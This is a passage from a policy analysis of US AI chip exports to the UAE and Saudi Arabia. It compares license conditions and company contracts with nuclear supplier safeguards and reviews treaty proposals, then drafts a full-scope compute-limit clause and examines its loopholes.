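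None of these promises about a company's own models is clearly a condition of supply. The "responsible AI" clause comes closest, because the US government was consulted on the contract and wanted security terms before Microsoft invested. The Seoul commitments have no visible connection to chip access. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed them too, and BIS put the company on the Entity List eight months later.

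The gap may not matter much yet. Just Security reports that even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models. The UAE also depends on foreign experts, since only about 15 percent of its AI workforce studied in the country. But a foreign official told CSIS that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in human-level AI, and that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to be able to do any human job soon.

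G42 has also publicly supported open models, whose weights anyone can download. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, quotes its chief executive, Peng Xiao: "Frontier open models are essential." If G42 released such a model, a Chinese company could download it without renting chips in the UAE, and BIS's rule on remote access would not prevent this.

### Chips compared with reactor fuel

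Without new fuel a reactor soon has to shut down, but chips that a supplier has already delivered keep working.

Suppose BIS cuts off G42 after it has installed 35,000 GB300s, and 5 percent of the working chips fail each year with no replacements. After four years, about 28,500 would still work. At full speed, they could match the largest known training run of mid-2026 in under three and a half months. G42 would miss Nvidia's security fixes and support for new techniques, but its existing software would keep running.

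G42 would lose ground to competitors. If the largest data center keeps doubling in capacity every seven months, a site that equals it today and gets no new chips will have about one thirty-fifth of the leader's capacity in three years. This is a serious threat to a country that wants to sell up-to-date AI services to the world.

The same threat to end chip deliveries would do much less to stop a developer from exceeding a fixed limit, such as a cap on the size of a training run. The developer may already have enough chips to exceed it when deliveries end, and better training methods will let it get more out of those chips each year.

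Manufacturers could make chips more like nuclear fuel by designing them to need a new authorization code every few months. O'Keefe mentions hardware that would prevent some risky uses, but calls the idea speculative and doubts that anyone yet knows how well it would resist a determined state. Huawei's chips would also become more attractive to buyers who worried that Washington could switch off American ones during a dispute over oil prices.

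### Chinese chips as an alternative

In late 2026 a Gulf state could not replace Nvidia as easily as India replaced its fuel suppliers at Tarapur.

The most recent public figure for a Chinese offer in the region is small. In August 2026 Huawei was seeking to supply more than 2,000 advanced AI chips for Egyptian government data centers, according to Al-Monitor's *China's Xi to visit Egypt for first time in decade* (2026). Even if each chip matched an H100, 2,000 of them would have less than 3 percent of the computing power of the 35,000 GB300s that the United States approved for G42 in 2025, and would take about eight years to do as much computation as the largest known training run. Huawei offered the UAE a few thousand older chips in 2025, so the quantities have apparently not grown much.

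Chinese AI companies were also still trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad in November 2026, which they would have less reason to do if Chinese factories had plenty of chips to spare.

China competes much better in models. Saudi Arabia chose the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic AI model, according to a story linked in Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) describes Chinese AI, robotaxis and factories arriving in the kingdom. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent also have data centers in the Gulf, and The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that an American strategy based on chips may struggle against China's cheap, powerful open models.

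That argument is persuasive. A developer that starts with a strong open model needs far less computing power than one that starts from nothing, and an American chip license does not control a Chinese model's weights. But the Gulf still depended on American chips for large-scale training from scratch at the end of 2026, and Washington could have asked for stricter terms.

### India in 2008, the UAE in 2026

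The nuclear suppliers made an exception for India, and BIS made one for the UAE, both partners that the United States wanted to keep close. India accepted more inspections in return, while the UAE made no new public security commitment and was exempted from the license terms on the chips it was importing.

The United States also had to persuade every other member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, to allow nuclear exports to India, whereas BIS changed the UAE's status on its own.

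The comparison partly favors the UAE. India had exploded nuclear devices and kept a weapons program closed to inspectors, while no international agreement forbids what the UAE is doing with AI. The nuclear suppliers also exempted India as a country, whereas BIS approved Emirati companies by name and can remove one without punishing the rest. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the new status will improve security.

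The law firm Squire Patton Boggs finds the UAE's place in country group A:5 odd because the country belongs to none of the four multilateral export control groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items), the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods). India belonged to none of them in 2008 either, but has since joined all except the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The UAE answers mainly to Washington for how it controls American technology. The firm thinks BIS might use the same model elsewhere, though this is not stated in the rule.

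### Contract or treaty

Nuclear suppliers used nonbinding guidelines to make buyers sign binding agreements with the IAEA. The Gulf deals require no such agreement. The buyer accepts a license condition or a company contract, and has no international duty once it lapses.

The advantage of a contract is speed. US officials gave Sheikh Tahnoun their demands in June 2023, and Microsoft had a signed agreement with G42 ten months later. Nuclear suppliers took 24 years after the NPT to agree on the full-scope condition, and AI is developing too fast for a process that long. But a supplier can drop conditions just as quickly, and G42's license terms lasted less than eight months.

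A contract can also cover details that a treaty among dozens of states would hardly regulate, such as how one company checks its customers or when it may share a cloud service with Egypt. But because these details are secret, other governments cannot judge whether the terms are adequate. Washington could mostly fix this by publishing the terms.

Supporters of contracts are right that a penalty works better when the supplier controls it. BIS can revoke a license without Russia's or China's vote, but it must have the will to act. A treaty would not create that will, though its other members could at least demand an explanation if BIS failed to act.

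Ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which an AI treaty might never get. Section 123 agreements on nuclear trade offer a middle course, since they bind both governments without ratification. Congress would have to pass a law to create an equivalent for chips, but later deals would not need a two-thirds vote.

The case against relying on one supplier grew stronger in November 2026. The Trump administration issued new rules to keep China from using American chips through overseas data centers (Arab News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Four days later, Arab News relayed a Financial Times report that the US had approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies (*US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026). The two policies can coexist, because BIS may prefer a sale it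 has licensed to a rental it cannot see. But an Emirati company that has just turned away a Chinese customer might reasonably ask why it had to, when the US had approved chip sales to Chinese companies.

Common rules do not stop members' interests from changing. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines did not keep the United States from offering Saudi Arabia looser enrichment terms in 2026, but they give the other members a text to cite when they object.

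The lack of an outside inspector is harder to excuse, but there is a reasonable defense. An international team could include people from rival states, who would enter buildings that hold American model weights. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that states might try to use a monitoring organization to gain access to the technology of leading labs. Limiting what inspectors see could reduce that risk. Leaving inspection to the supplier and its business partner avoids it, but outsiders then have to trust what those two report.

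Finally, a government that controls the terms alone can trade them for something else, such as investment or help in a war. Defenders could fairly answer that India's exemption was also a geopolitical favor, and that the nuclear suppliers' rules did not prevent it. But those rules did make the favor slower, more public and harder to grant.

### Proposals for a suppliers' condition on chips

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is the nearest AI equivalent of the Warsaw decision. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had not been found compliant with the standards of an international AI agency. Belfield compares this to Article III of the NPT, but the agreement is stricter because it tests the whole state, while Article III let suppliers sell to states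 outside the treaty if the exported material was under inspection.

How well the agreement works then depends mainly on what the agency's standards cover. If a state could comply just by guarding its chips from smugglers, the agreement would repeat the main weakness of the Gulf deals on a larger scale.

Trager and colleagues propose that an International AI Organization certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or projects. That would prevent the UAE from pointing to G42's good behavior while e& worked with Huawei. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international body would check the regulators. This protects trade secrets, but in the UAE the regulator would have to stand up to a company whose chairman is the national security adviser.

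Their proposal addresses the problem that chips keep working after delivery. Certified states could also ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places. A Gulf company with all the chips it needs would still need foreign customers, so the ban would still hurt it after the last delivery. Certification could depend on enforcing the bans, so a state that kept trading with a haven would risk losing its own certificate.

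The plan covers only civilian AI. That is a large gap in the UAE, where the Ministry of Defense can import American chips without a license and could host a forbidden training run.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" offers states more of a reward. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and keep dangerous capabilities from nonmembers, and the leading AI states would share the benefits, for example through subsidized models, computing power or cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips. O'Keefe recognizes that a state might collect the benefits and then leave with the hardware. Sharing access to a model over a network reduces this risk, because the supplier can close the account. O'Keefe also worries that governments will go easy on their national champions, a concern that fits the Gulf fairly well.

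The strictest proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to any state outside the agreement. Unlike the nuclear suppliers' rule, the treaty would not let an outside state buy simply by accepting inspection. This would put great pressure on the UAE to join, provided China also joined instead of supplying states outside the agreement.

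Other proposals would leave the United States in charge. Chavez wants published criteria for access, including a country's institutions, the intended use and the size of the project. Where local law cannot support oversight, buyers would accept monitoring while the chips run and limits on their access to frontier capabilities. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends security measures to ensure that the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not overtake the United States in AI computing power. This could limit their frontier training, but only relative to the United States, so the limit could rise as American data centers grew.

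Any of these plans would need better ways to verify how people use chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes between what a national regulator and a treaty inspectorate need from verification hardware. BIS might accept a chip's usage report because it trusts Nvidia, but a treaty body with Chinese members would want a way to check the report without trusting Nvidia or BIS.

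### A full-scope clause and its loopholes

A clause that made a US–UAE deal full-scope might read:

> The UAE shall ensure that no person trains an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations in its territory, or anywhere on chips that it or its companies control, without the inspector's prior approval. This duty covers all current and future chips from all suppliers, and all users, including the government and armed forces. The UAE shall declare every data center of 5 megawatts or more, and shall admit inspectors to any site within 24 hours. These duties last as long as any supplied chip works. After a breach, the United States shall stop supplying chips, parts and software.

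The phrase "now and in the future" serves the same purpose as in the Warsaw decision, and the long duration follows that of the 2009 nuclear agreement with the UAE. The clause would cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, but it still has several gaps.

The 5-megawatt threshold for declaring a site is too high. At Humain's planned density, a site just below it could hold about 1,500 GB300s, which equal more than 3,000 H100s. At full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a year, and the UAE would never have to declare them. With a 1-megawatt threshold, the same run at an undeclared site would take about five years. Linked sites should count as one, as they do in BIS's November rule. Otherwise, an operator could avoid declaration by building ten small ones.

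A company could download an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and add 5 × 10²⁵ of its own. The company's own training would stay under the limit, but the total used to train the model would be well above it. The drafters could count the original training too, but then a hospital adapting the model to Arabic medical records would need an inspector's approval. Exempting additions below 10²⁴ operations, about a month's work for 400 H100s, would spare most such users.

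Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so the models allowed under a limit of 10²⁶ operations will become more dangerous every year. If the inspector can lower the limit, the UAE is agreeing to a restriction it can't foresee, but if both governments must consent to a change, the limit will probably stay where it is.

G42 moved its Chinese shares to a company that the same sheikh oversees, and it could do something similar with a data center abroad. If an Emirati fund held 49 percent and a friendly foreign investor held the rest, the UAE could deny controlling it. The clause should define control by who decides what the chips run, regardless of who owns the shares.

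The clause's phrase "no person" includes American companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, so Washington would probably ask for an exemption. If it got one, an American developer could train models in Abu Dhabi that the clause forbids G42 to train, and the UAE would still be a haven for such training unless US law applied to the company there.

No international AI inspectorate exists, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to do the inspecting at first, much as the 2009 US-UAE nuclear agreement made the United States the fallback if the IAEA stopped inspecting. BIS would then be deciding whether foreign rivals of American companies could train their models, so the UAE would want to be able to appeal to someone else.

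If a breach occurs after delivery, the clause ends supply but cannot retrieve the 28,500 chips that would still be running four years later. Smaller installments would reduce the number at risk, but the UAE would have little reason to accept them now that its main companies can import without a license.

The UAE could also object that the United States has accepted no such limit on its own developers. The NPT is unequal in the same way, but it commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology. The UAE would surely want a promise of equal treatment like the one in its 2009 nuclear agreement. A looser chip deal for Saudi Arabia would then give the UAE grounds to reopen the clause.
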